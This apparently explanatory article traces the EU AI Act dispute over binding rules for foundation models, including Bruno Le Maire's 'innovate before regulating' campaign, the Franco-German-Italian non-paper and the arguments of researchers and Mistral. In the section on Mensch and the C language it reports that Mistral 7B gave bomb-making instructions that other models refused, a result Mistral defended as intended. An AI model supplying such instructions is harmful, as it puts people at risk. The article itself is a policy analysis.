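# Bruno Le Maire's campaign against binding foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

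## How foundation models became the main dispute over the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the last months of the negotiations, the main dispute was whether to impose binding duties on companies that develop foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. France and Germany led the resistance to such duties, and Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, argued publicly that Europe should innovate before regulating.

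Le Maire had run the economy ministry since 2017, and from 2022 his title also covered "industrial and digital sovereignty", which brought digital policy into his ministry. Jean-Noël Barrot, the junior minister for digital affairs, worked within that ministry. President Emmanuel Macron also spoke on the subject himself. The French company with the most at stake was Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in April 2023 to develop foundation models. Cédric O, who was digital minister until May 2022, then became a "co-founding advisor" of Mistral, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

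### A law that graded uses

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the Commission modelled its 2021 proposal partly on EU product safety law. Under such law, a manufacturer sells a product for a stated purpose, checks that it is safe for that use and remains responsible for it after the sale. The AI Act's equivalent of the manufacturer is the provider, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A deployer uses a system in its own work.

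A provider's obligations depended on the system's intended use. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, impose heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones, require some transparency for certain others and leave the rest alone. It expected high-risk applications to make up no more than 5% to 15% of the total, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the rules and their history.

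A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage risks, check its data and document how the software works, because recruitment is on the high-risk list. But the company might have built its software on another developer's large language model, which is also used to write advertising copy, summarise court judgments and help children with their homework. That model has no single intended purpose to look up on the list.

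Under the 2021 proposal, the duties would have fallen on the recruitment company. The proposal contained little about the model's developer beyond a line in the preamble that suppliers of components, including pre-trained models, "should cooperate, as appropriate". Yet the developer chose the training data and ran the early tests. If the model gives women's CVs lower scores because of something in that data, the recruitment company may notice the pattern but be unable to find its source. The Commission had mostly been thinking of narrow models, trained for one task such as classifying images, and buyers of those could reasonably be expected to obtain whatever information they needed.

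### France's proposal of May 2022

The first attempt to deal with the gap left the developers out. In November 2021 Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating six-month presidency and so drafted its compromise texts, added an Article 52a. Under this article, putting a general-purpose AI system on the market would not by itself bring the system under the law, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose would count as the provider. Several governments commented on the draft, and by spring 2022 France, which held the presidency next, was reviewing their suggestions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

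On 13 May 2022 the French presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), which replaced the Slovenian article and put duties on the developer instead. If a general-purpose system "may be used" as a high-risk system or part of one, its provider would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider would assess its own compliance, keep the documentation ready for the authorities for ten years and give companies downstream the information they needed. These duties applied even to a pre-trained model that the customer was going to fine-tune. Because a general-purpose system has no specific intended purpose, references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk requirements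 were to be read as references to the system's possible use.

A provider could avoid the new requirements by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Micro, small and medium-sized companies were exempt altogether. Mistral did not exist yet, but a start-up of its size in 2023 would probably have qualified. France therefore proposed to regulate these systems for the uses they might have, which for a large language model is nearly the same as regulating it whatever its use, unless the provider opts out.

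The French presidency defended the change three days later in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The presidency wanted "a fair distribution of responsibilities and a level playing field" along the whole chain from developer to final product. Le Maire was already economy minister, and Cédric O was in his last days as digital minister, but neither document ties them personally to the drafting.

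The Council settled its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, by then under a Czech presidency. It kept the opt-out and the idea of extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details to a later Commission act. Two accounts of this decision differ, though they could both be true. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* treats it as a way of avoiding a clash between governments whose views were drifting apart. Corporate Europe Observatory, more critically, points to intense lobbying by the large technology companies, which wanted compliance to fall on the businesses that used their models.

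### ChatGPT and Article 28b

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted its position. By January ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and the Council's position already looked dated. Parliament had been slower to settle its own, so it could still react.

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the Act, suggested classing as high-risk any system that could write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk. Parliament dropped the idea and wrote separate rules for foundation models. It adopted them on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

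The new rules stood in Article 28b of the European Parliament's amendments. Before releasing a foundation model, its provider would have to:

- identify the harm the model could foreseeably do to people's health, safety or basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, reduce it, and document whatever risk remained;
- use only datasets under proper governance, with checks on their sources and possible biases;
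- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with independent experts involved;
- cut energy use and build in the means to measure it;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for companies downstream, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

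Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Unlike the French text of 2022, Article 28b applied whether or not a model was intended for high-risk uses, so a provider could no longer avoid the rules by excluding such uses in its instructions. The article also covered open-source models and made no exception for small companies such as Mistral, which was about two months old when Parliament voted. Cédric O called the provisions "counterproductive", while some civil society groups thought them too narrow because Parliament had earlier considered covering general-purpose systems more broadly.

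### Trilogues and blocking minorities

Parliament and the Council now had different texts and needed a common one. EU institutions usually negotiate one in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings among negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They work from a table with four columns: the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and a space for the compromise. Politicians meet for the main sessions, and officials and advisers go through the text in technical meetings in between. The Commission's official role is to mediate. Because the meetings are closed, much of what outsiders know about the autumn 2023 talks comes from leaked drafts and journalists' unnamed sources.

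The country that holds the presidency negotiates for the Council, but the other governments have to approve the result. At least 15 of the 27 states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page. An abstention counts as a vote against.

This gives large countries a great deal of weight, though not quite a veto. France, Germany and Italy together have close to half of the EU's population, so if all three refuse, the other 24 countries cannot reach 65%. But a blocking minority must also include at least four states, so if only three vote against, the majority stands regardless of population. The four-state minimum is meant to stop a few large countries from blocking laws on their own (Poptcheva and Devaney, 2014). France, Germany and Italy therefore needed one more country, of any size. In practice that requirement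 is easy to meet, and a presidency facing opposition from three such large countries has good reason to assume that a fourth will join them.

### The two-tier approach

By autumn 2023 Spain held the Council presidency. Parliament wanted duties for every foundation model, while the Council's text tied duties to high-risk uses. The compromise that took shape in October placed light duties on all foundation models and stricter ones on the most capable.

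Accounts differ on who proposed the two-tier approach to foundation models. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, credits Parliament and the Spanish presidency. Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, attributes the proposal to the Commission and describes Spain as pushing for it. The dates support Stanford's version, since the Commission raised a "two-tier compromise solution" orally at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023), which relays reporting by the French outlet Contexte. Developers of all foundation models would follow good practices, such as documentation and testing, and those whose models had significant impact would face further requirements, such as evaluation or outside audits. The threshold between the tiers was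 still undecided, though one source at the Commission thought it might be based on size.

Spain then put the idea in writing in a document it sent to the other governments on 17 October, which set out possible compromises on foundation models and other issues, according to a Euractiv article that the Portuguese consumer-law association apDC reposted as *AI Act* (2023). Parliament contributed less to the idea. It had already separated foundation models from other general-purpose systems, but Article 28b did not grade them by capability.

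The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement of 24 October, describes three proposed tiers. All foundation models would carry transparency duties. "Very capable" ones, which Spain proposed to define by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), would carry additional requirements. Separate rules would cover general-purpose systems with a large number of registered users. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells's *Digital Transformation Newsletter December 2023* (2023), the basic tier would require information about a model's architecture, training and benchmark results, plus respect for EU copyright law, and independent auditors would regularly check the very capable models.

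At this stage a deal looked likely. Gulf News reported before the late-October trilogue that negotiators from all three institutions backed stricter rules for the largest models, though its sources warned that the agreement was preliminary. It compared the plan with the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the biggest online platforms. Not all of industry was hostile either. The European AI Forum issued its statement with three companies, including Aleph Alpha, Germany's nearest counterpart to Mistral. They rejected training compute as a measure of risk because they considered it a poor indicator of what a model can do, quickly outdated and easy to circumvent. But they accepted documentation and internal testing for every foundation model, and proposed outside testing and independent audits for developers who kept their models closed.

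On 7 November, Spain went on to propose that the Commission alone should investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, and have the power to demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

### The breakdown of 10 November 2023

The talks broke down three days later, at a technical meeting on Friday 10 November. IAPP (2023), the association of privacy professionals, reported that several large member states, including France and Germany, asked for the proposed rules on foundation models to be withdrawn. Parliament's representatives walked out together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate on the subject, according to the German news service Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

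Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* dates the meeting to 9 November and places it in the Council's working party on telecommunications. The article probably conflates two meetings, since Parliament does not sit in that working party. Governments would have objected there on the Thursday, and Parliament's team would have faced the consequences at a separate meeting the next day.

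Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss who had also left, said the following week that on the day he would have given the law a "0% or 10% chance" of passing. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, which carries the interview, also reports that France and Germany justified their position by saying the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Italy soon publicly joined them. By 21 November Table.Media, again under the title *AI Act* (2023), saw no prospect of a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules on foundation models.

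Tech Policy Press calls the shift a "U-turn", which is broadly right for France. Eighteen months earlier, its presidency had drafted binding duties for the developers of general-purpose systems, and now its government wanted such duties out of the law. The reversal was not total, because a presidency drafts for all the member states and the text of May 2022 was never purely a French national position. That text also exempted small companies and any provider that ruled out high-risk uses in good faith, while Article 28b had neither exemption. But France also opposed the Spanish plan, which was milder than Article 28b for most models. Later in November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, in an informal position document known as a non-paper. This system would have required less of a large developer than France's own 2022 draft.

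## Le Maire's case for innovating first and regulating uses

Le Maire made parts of his case at five events between October 2023 and March 2024. Most were about investment, and he usually mentioned regulation in passing. In 2023, he accepted the AI Act as a law on how people use AI, but argued that it should not regulate the underlying models. This position was narrower than his slogan, that Europe should innovate before it regulates, which sounds like opposition to any AI law.

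### From Bpifrance to Berlin

On 5 October 2023 Le Maire spoke at a conference of Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. He wanted Tibi, a government-led scheme for funding technology companies, to raise €12 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023). He said France and Europe needed their own generative AI and should think about innovating and investing before regulating. Otherwise, he said, they would be "overtaken a second time by American or Chinese technologies". The first time was presumably the rise of internet platforms and cloud services.

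On 30 October he met Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, and Adolfo Urso, the Italian enterprise minister, in Rome. In their joint statement, included in the Italian Embassy in Paris' *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull’intelligenza artificiale*, the ministers welcomed the progress towards an AI law and asked for an "innovation-friendly and risk-based approach". Le Maire's own paragraph praised Europe's universities, computing infrastructure and entrepreneurs, and said the coming legislation would mitigate the risks. Habeck, rather than Le Maire, mentioned general-purpose AI and wanted rules "where specific risks arise in application". At the press conference, Le Maire said the United States had invested €50 billion in AI the year before, compared with €10 billion in China and €5 billion in the EU, according to The Peninsula's *Italy, France, Germany back 'innovation-friendly'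 approach to AI* (2023).

Le Maire and Barrot then represented France at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to a document from France's National Assembly. There Le Maire came closest to taking a side in the trilogue. "Before regulating, we must innovate," he said, and he named Mistral as a promising company. He also suggested, according to a paraphrase in TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the models. The talks in Brussels broke down about a week later.

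Le Maire gave his fullest explanation on 15 February 2024, at the opening of Google's AI hub in Paris, in front of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to his ministry's transcript, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l’occasion de l’ouverture du Hub* (2024), he said that Europeans habitually regulated before innovating and that he intended to do the reverse. He called regulation "very good" but said that people who start by regulating an innovation generally do so because they have not mastered it. He preferred to innovate first and then put up "all the barriers that are necessary". He did not mention the deal on the AI Act that negotiators had reached two months earlier.

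In Berlin on 19 March, he made the same complaint about EU rules in general. He said Europe needed "a better balance between the production of goods and the production of standards", and that it should pause its regulatory efforts and consider joint debt to pay for innovation. *Bruno Le Maire thinks EU should focus on innovation* (Denuit and Marchal, 2024) reports the speech without mentioning AI, so it is evidence of his general outlook and only indirectly of what he wanted from the AI Act.

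Le Maire's dealings with the French parliament reveal more about that outlook than about his argument on AI. In February 2024 Vincent Ledoux, a member of Macron's party, asked Le Maire's ministry how the state meant to regulate AI and whether it favoured a dedicated French authority. The question in Ledoux (2024), *Intelligence artificielle*, went to the digital ministry and lapsed without an answer in June, when the Assembly's term ended. In May the chair of the economic affairs committee asked Le Maire about digital sovereignty, but his opening statement dealt with cars, batteries and heat pumps, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 65* (2024).

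At that hearing he blamed the collapse of Europe's chemical industry on energy costs and "very strict" standards. But he also took credit for reserving France's electric-car subsidies for vehicles with the best environmental performance, which in practice meant European ones, and said this had cut imports from China by 44%. So Le Maire was comfortable with demanding standards that European manufacturers could already meet and their competitors could not, but Europe had few AI companies for such standards to favour.

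### Four premises

The argument against regulating models starts from the idea that harm depends on how a model is used. A model can keep someone from getting a job when it ranks applicants, but not when it drafts advertising copy. A rule on recruitment software covers every such product, whichever model it runs on, without placing the burden on copywriters that a rule on the model would. Under this approach, the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Fortune, 2023). The Commission had also designed the Act this way in 2021, so Le Maire could present himself as defending the original plan against a late addition.

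Compliance would also burden the newest and smallest developers most if documentation, testing and audits cost every developer roughly the same. A hypothetical bill of €5 million would have been almost 5% of the €105 million Mistral raised in its first funding round, but negligible for Google. Le Maire's mention of Mistral at Bletchley suggests this argument, but Habeck made it more explicitly. At a panel in October, TIME reported, he warned that very large companies could comply with an over-strict Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha might struggle. The economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, has made the same general point about incumbents and new entrants, according to Science|Business.

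Taken literally, Le Maire's remark about mastery means only that countries that regulate a technology first tend to be the ones that cannot build it. This is a reason to wait only if such countries also write bad rules because they do not know what is technically feasible or what will matter in two years. The AI Act is a decent example, since ChatGPT made the Commission's proposal outdated within two years. But Le Maire gave no test for when Europe would have mastered the technology well enough to regulate it.

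Le Maire's remaining premise is that without its own models, Europe will depend on American and Chinese ones. He mostly spoke of this as a race. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, explained the dependence in more detail under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said that a foreign supplier can cut off access, including for armies, and that models reflect their makers' choices about language, culture and ethics. He also said that a continent that imports all its digital services has no leverage over the countries that sell them.

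Cédric O went further the next day, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He told the inquiry that regulation "will unfortunately always come too late" and that Europeans cannot defend their values without companies able to compete with American ones. This is probably the best version of the case for innovating first. If Europe has no developers of its own, even a well-written law leaves it choosing among products that others designed, and its threat to keep a model off the market mostly hurts its own users.

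But the four premises do not all support the same policy. If the risk lies only in the use, Europe should never regulate models, even after it has mastered them. If the problem is timing, it should regulate them later. If the problem is the burden on small companies, it can exempt those companies, as France's own draft of May 2022 did.

If the problem is dependence, the main remedy is money, as Le Maire himself thought. At the Google opening he called investment Europe's "first weakness", said Europe needed tens of billions of euros, and proposed a union of European capital markets to raise them. Mensch thought the AI Act premature and too focused on technology, but by March 2025 he found it "in a workable state" and did not consider it Europe's biggest problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Le Maire could have replied that capital markets take years to build, but in November 2023 governments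 could still change the Act in a few weeks at almost no expense.

### Mensch and the C language

Mensch was making a parallel argument in public. The day before Le Maire's Bpifrance speech, he described Mistral's models as "middleware", a tool for developers that was almost a programming language. Critics had found that Mistral 7B, the company's newly released first model, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought the best way to achieve safety was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse. In his view, application makers were responsible for distributing their applications safely, and model makers should supply the tools for doing so.

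On 16 November, six days after the trilogue talks broke down, Mensch made a legal argument that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. People can write malware in C, a widely used programming language, but Mensch argued that governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. He described language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer than C, and wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

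The comparison works well for a company that builds a product on a model, since that company decides what the product does, as a programmer does with C. It works less well for the bomb instructions, because Mistral 7B supplied the knowledge, whereas a programmer who wants to write malware in C has to know how.

Le Maire and Mistral agreed that the law should cover applications. Both also saw the large American companies as competitors. Mensch told TIME that regulating applications was the only enforceable option and the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit those companies. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, said in October that foundational technology needed no regulation "at all", although his company accepted some duties in the European AI Forum's statement that month.

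Le Maire and Mensch differed on what should happen later. Le Maire promised safeguards once Europe had innovated, so his argument grows weaker as European companies catch up. Mensch's argument in November 2023, that a model is like a programming language, would apply equally in ten years. He later called the Act premature, which is closer to Le Maire's reasoning. They also differed, less sharply, over Google. Le Maire thanked Pichai for investing in Paris and saw the hub as an opportunity for France, while Mensch had told the Sifted audience that he meant to win over European customers who would not want to rely on American providers.

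### The Franco-German-Italian non-paper

Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The joint document is about two pages long.

The governments endorsed the Act, which in their view "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They therefore wanted to separate models from general-purpose AI systems, which are available for specific applications. They considered regulating the systems compatible with a risk-based law. For foundation models, they opposed both "un-tested norms" and the two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

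These codes could follow the principles of the Hiroshima process, under which the G7 had just agreed on a code for developers of advanced AI, and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged companies to adopt codes of conduct. Both were voluntary. The mandatory part of the proposal was the model card.

Every developer of a foundation model would have to write a model card for each model and make it available. The card would tell users how the model worked and what it could and could not do. The governments gave examples of its contents from existing industry practice: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the model's intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses.

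An "AI governance body" could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. The governments also suggested using European technical standards to keep the system up to date.

There would be no sanctions at first. During an observation period, whose length the governments left open, other parties would have to repeatedly observe and report breaches that the developers left uncorrected. A sanction system "could" follow only after officials had analysed the failures and assessed the impact of possible remedies. The condition mentions only breaches of transparency requirements, so as worded, a developer that did no security testing and admitted it on the model card might never have triggered the process.

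The code would apply to developers of every size. An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, mainly American ones, but the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European companies less, according to The Decoder. That is a sensible commercial worry, but the argument about compliance costs would favour exempting smaller companies. The two are compatible only if the duties are cheap to meet, as writing a model card is. The Decoder also described the rules as voluntary until a company signed up to them, whereas Italy, France and Germany wrote that developers "would have to" produce the cards. The three governments did not specify which legal instrument would require this.

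A larger difficulty is that the model card requirement applies to the model itself. A developer would have to produce a card for each foundation model, however customers used it, and cover bias and security testing in it. The governments also wanted the code to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse". Both requirements are hard to reconcile with the governments' claim that the risk lies in the application.

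They had a possible defence, since they wanted the codes to ensure that information flowed along the value chain. Companies that build on someone else's model depend on its developer for information, so even a law on uses needs some disclosure. On this reading, the card supports the rules on applications. But those companies need to be sure of getting the information, and a duty without a penalty gives them little to rely on if the developer refuses. The defence also concedes the main principle, that developers must disclose something about every model, so the remaining dispute is about how much they must disclose and who enforces it.

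### Le Maire's own hand in the text

No minister's name appears on the non-paper, but German officials defended it in public. *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report published by Inquirer Technology, quotes Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Habeck's ministry, as saying "we have developed a proposal". It also reports that Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was very pleased with the agreement, but it quotes no French minister. A French spokesperson in Brussels sent TIME a general statement in favour of "proportionate and balanced regulation".

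The clearest link between Le Maire and the non-paper is a line in the three economy ministers' Rome statement of 30 October, in which they committed themselves to "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The non-paper uses the same words, including the stray capital letter, so whoever drafted it was working from a text that Le Maire had agreed to. His remarks at Bletchley also match the non-paper's main principle. But the Rome statement does not mention model cards, codes of conduct or delayed sanctions, and Le Maire proposed none of these at the five events.

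Others in Paris and Berlin broadly agreed. After a joint French-German cabinet meeting in October, Macron said he did not want regulation that would "stifle innovation", and German chancellor Olaf Scholz said the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. Social Europe credits Cédric O, then in charge of Mistral's EU relations, with a key role in pushing the French government to oppose rules on foundation models. Le Maire shares political responsibility for France's position because he was the minister responsible for digital policy and publicly defended the principle. However, no document shows that he wrote the non-paper or chose its terms.

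## The case for binding rules, and who stood to gain from dropping them

Axel Voss rejected the non-paper within days. The German conservative had opposed Parliament's first plan for text-generating AI, so he was not a keen regulator. But he wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act" (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). He was simplifying, since Article 28b also covered energy use and testing with independent experts. Still, if self-regulation would require most of the same things, the governments were mainly objecting to enforcement.

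Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in Le Monde's *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* (2023) that voluntary commitments were not enough, "as we saw with social networks". Bareis similarly argued that large technology companies took responsibility for hate speech only after governments regulated them. AI developers might behave better than those companies did, but the non-paper gave them little additional incentive to do so.

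### The researchers' letters

On 27 November 2023, fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, published *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* in Le Monde. They tried to answer Le Maire by arguing, as he did, from the interests of French industry.

They argued that the models are unreliable and that even their designers do not understand precisely how they work. A law that regulates only the products built on the models would therefore make other companies responsible for faults they did not cause. In France those companies include aircraft and car manufacturers, hospital suppliers and energy firms, whose success depends on mastering the critical parts of what they sell. So exempting the developers would hurt far more of French industry than it helped.

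Bengio and colleagues added that European developers would gain from binding rules, because compliance would mark them as trustworthy. This is speculative, but France, Germany and Italy seem to have partly believed it, since they wanted their own code to cover small companies for a similar reason.

Another group, including Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the German government. According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, they argued that only developers know a model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses, so nobody else will reduce the risks if developers do not. They also warned that small companies could not afford the liability and compliance costs of an unsafe model. Dropping foundation models from the Act, they wrote, would be a "historic failure".

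Wil van der Aalst, a professor at Aachen, told the magazine that foundation models are like a pizza base because everything else rests on them. He feared that one model would dominate the market as Google dominates search, and that customers would then find it hard to avoid any faults it had.

Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to avoid accountability, according to ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023). This is a fairer reply to Le Maire's slogan than to his argument, which was about whether innovation or regulation should come first. Callamard's more specific worry was that AI already magnifies discrimination in policing, welfare and border control. The Act could regulate those uses without regulating the models themselves, so her examples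 support the law as a whole better than they support Article 28b.

### A biased hiring tool

The researchers and Le Maire disagreed most directly about where risk comes from. Suppose a ten-person company sells recruitment software that runs on a large language model rented from a developer abroad. If a customer complains that the software shortlists very few women, the company cannot see the training data or the developer's test results.

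The company can check this on its own by taking a few hundred CVs, changing only the details that reveal the applicant's sex, running both versions through the software and comparing the scores. It is better placed to do this than the developer, because the result depends on the company's instructions to the model, its customers' job descriptions and how the software turns the model's answers into a ranking.

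Fixing the bias is harder. The company can delete names, but the model may still infer an applicant's sex from a career break or a women's football team. The company can also rewrite the model's instructions, adjust the ranking or switch to another model, and then test again. Any of these might work, but the company would not know why the bias had arisen, and the developer's next update could bring it back.

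The developer can look for the cause in the training data and retrain the model, which would help every customer at once. If 200 companies each spent €20,000 dealing with the same fault, together they would spend €4 million on a problem the developer might be able to correct once. Bareis had this shift in costs in mind when he wrote that the non-paper would move the burden to thousands of small companies and public agencies.

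However, the developer may never find out that its model ranks job applicants. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued that model providers cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build. That is right, and it is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every hiring decision. But the developer can still be required to disclose its tests, because it can describe its data, the biases it looked for and what it found without knowing who its customers are.

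So the example suits neither a law that covers only uses nor one that covers only models. The non-paper's model cards would have included the results of bias studies, which the recruitment company needs. But if the developer left them out, a company of ten people probably could not insist on them in its contract, as a large manufacturer could.

### Harmless uses

The main reply is that most uses of a powerful model are harmless. Cédric O made this argument under oath on 13 May 2026, before the French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026). He complained that the Act regulates a model's power whether people use it to study clouds, develop drugs or recommend cat videos. He also borrowed the engineer Luc Julia's comparison that no law regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with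 them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

Mensch had put it more bluntly in November 2023, in the statement that Willison quoted: "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." The metaphor is poorly chosen, because the EU does regulate engines. Engines for construction machinery have to meet emission limits before manufacturers can sell them, regardless of how the machinery will be used.

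The argument is strongest against requiring every developer to assess every conceivable risk. It is weaker against requiring documentation, which costs about the same however customers use the model. It is weakest on deliberate misuse, because people who intend harm will not carry out risk assessments. Bengio and colleagues expected foundation models to feed disinformation and fraud. The police can pursue a fraudster afterwards, but the developer may be the only company able to make the fraud harder beforehand.

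O also conceded a good deal, telling the inquiry he would accept very strong obligations for companies in risky fields or with enough users to matter to the whole market. In October 2023 Le Monde had reported that negotiators were considering three criteria for selecting the most important models: training compute, the number of users and the number of business customers in the EU. O's objection in 2026 was therefore mostly to the compute criterion. He expected powerful models to become easier to train, so that a compute threshold would eventually catch small companies doing harmless things.

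### What the rules cost Mistral

In October 2023 Cédric O warned that the AI Act could "kill" Mistral. He also said that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models, according to AI Business' *France*. Mistral had sounded calmer in July, a month after Parliament adopted Article 28b. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reported that the company intended to comply fully with the Act, and suggested that regulation might be why it could succeed against better-funded American rivals.

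Once the Act's text was final, Mensch told Le Monde it was "perfectly manageable for us" (quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said the Act was "fine" after improvements "on the finish line".

These verdicts do not prove O wrong, because he was warning about a draft that negotiators later softened. Nobody knows what Article 28b would have done to Mistral, which had only 22 employees in its early months. Mensch's verdict is better evidence against the non-paper than against O, because France, Germany and Italy had opposed any binding duties on foundation models, and the final Act contains some.

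On 12 May 2026, the day before O's hearing, Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral had 1,000 employees, a valuation of €12 billion and a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). He said its five-person compliance team handled data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act. He found compliance tedious but affordable, but said a new founder facing the same rules would be frightened and might move to the United States.

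His own numbers help explain the worry. Five people are half a percent of Mistral's present staff, but they would have been nearly a quarter of a company with 22 employees. A company that small might not need a team of five, and most of the team's work might come from data protection law. Still, some of the cost is fixed, and this is the one part of Le Maire's case that both the researchers and Mistral accepted. They disagreed about whether it would fall on the small companies that train models or on the far more numerous ones that build on them.

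Mensch said the main burden was the lack of a single market, rather than the AI Act, because Mistral had to set up separate companies and learn different tax and employment rules in about ten countries. He also thought regulation could not protect European companies from American ones, since it favours businesses large enough to absorb the cost and lobby over the details.

O agreed that Mistral could cope and said the burden fell on smaller companies, which spend their time and money on lawyers and paperwork. He could not remember which articles were at fault when Chatelain asked, and when she asked which rules affected AI companies with one to ten employees, he said he did not know the subject as a whole. His complaint about uncertainty was stronger, because founders often cannot tell whether data protection law or the AI Act takes precedence.

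O's position had changed by then. His new company, with about thirty employees, adapts other developers' models for education and sells the results to parents, so its situation is much like the recruitment company's. He regretted that the EU was postponing the high-risk rules, including those on children, even though the rules would not help his business.

O also asked whether anyone could have founded Mistral after the Act. Mistral's success doesn't show that they could, because the company had already raised several hundred million euros by the time the law arrived. Chatelain replied that people were still founding AI start-ups in France every day, but neither of them knew how many founders had given up or left.

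The hearings produced no measured costs for the rules on models. Chatelain said her inquiry had been asking for macroeconomic studies, for example of how the EU's data protection law had affected companies, and nobody had been able to supply one. O had none either. An opinion article from the FII Institute (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply. These figures are evidence that regulation slows firms down, but they do not measure costs, and the article attributes the problem to many EU digital laws, not the AI Act alone. The survey also includes developers in Britain, where the Act applies only if they sell into the EU.

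The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) found that companies struggled less with the Act itself than with its overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and finance. Small companies often could not work out which rules applied to them. Most of these overlaps concern products, so dropping the duties on foundation models would have done little to reduce them.

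### Mistral's access to government

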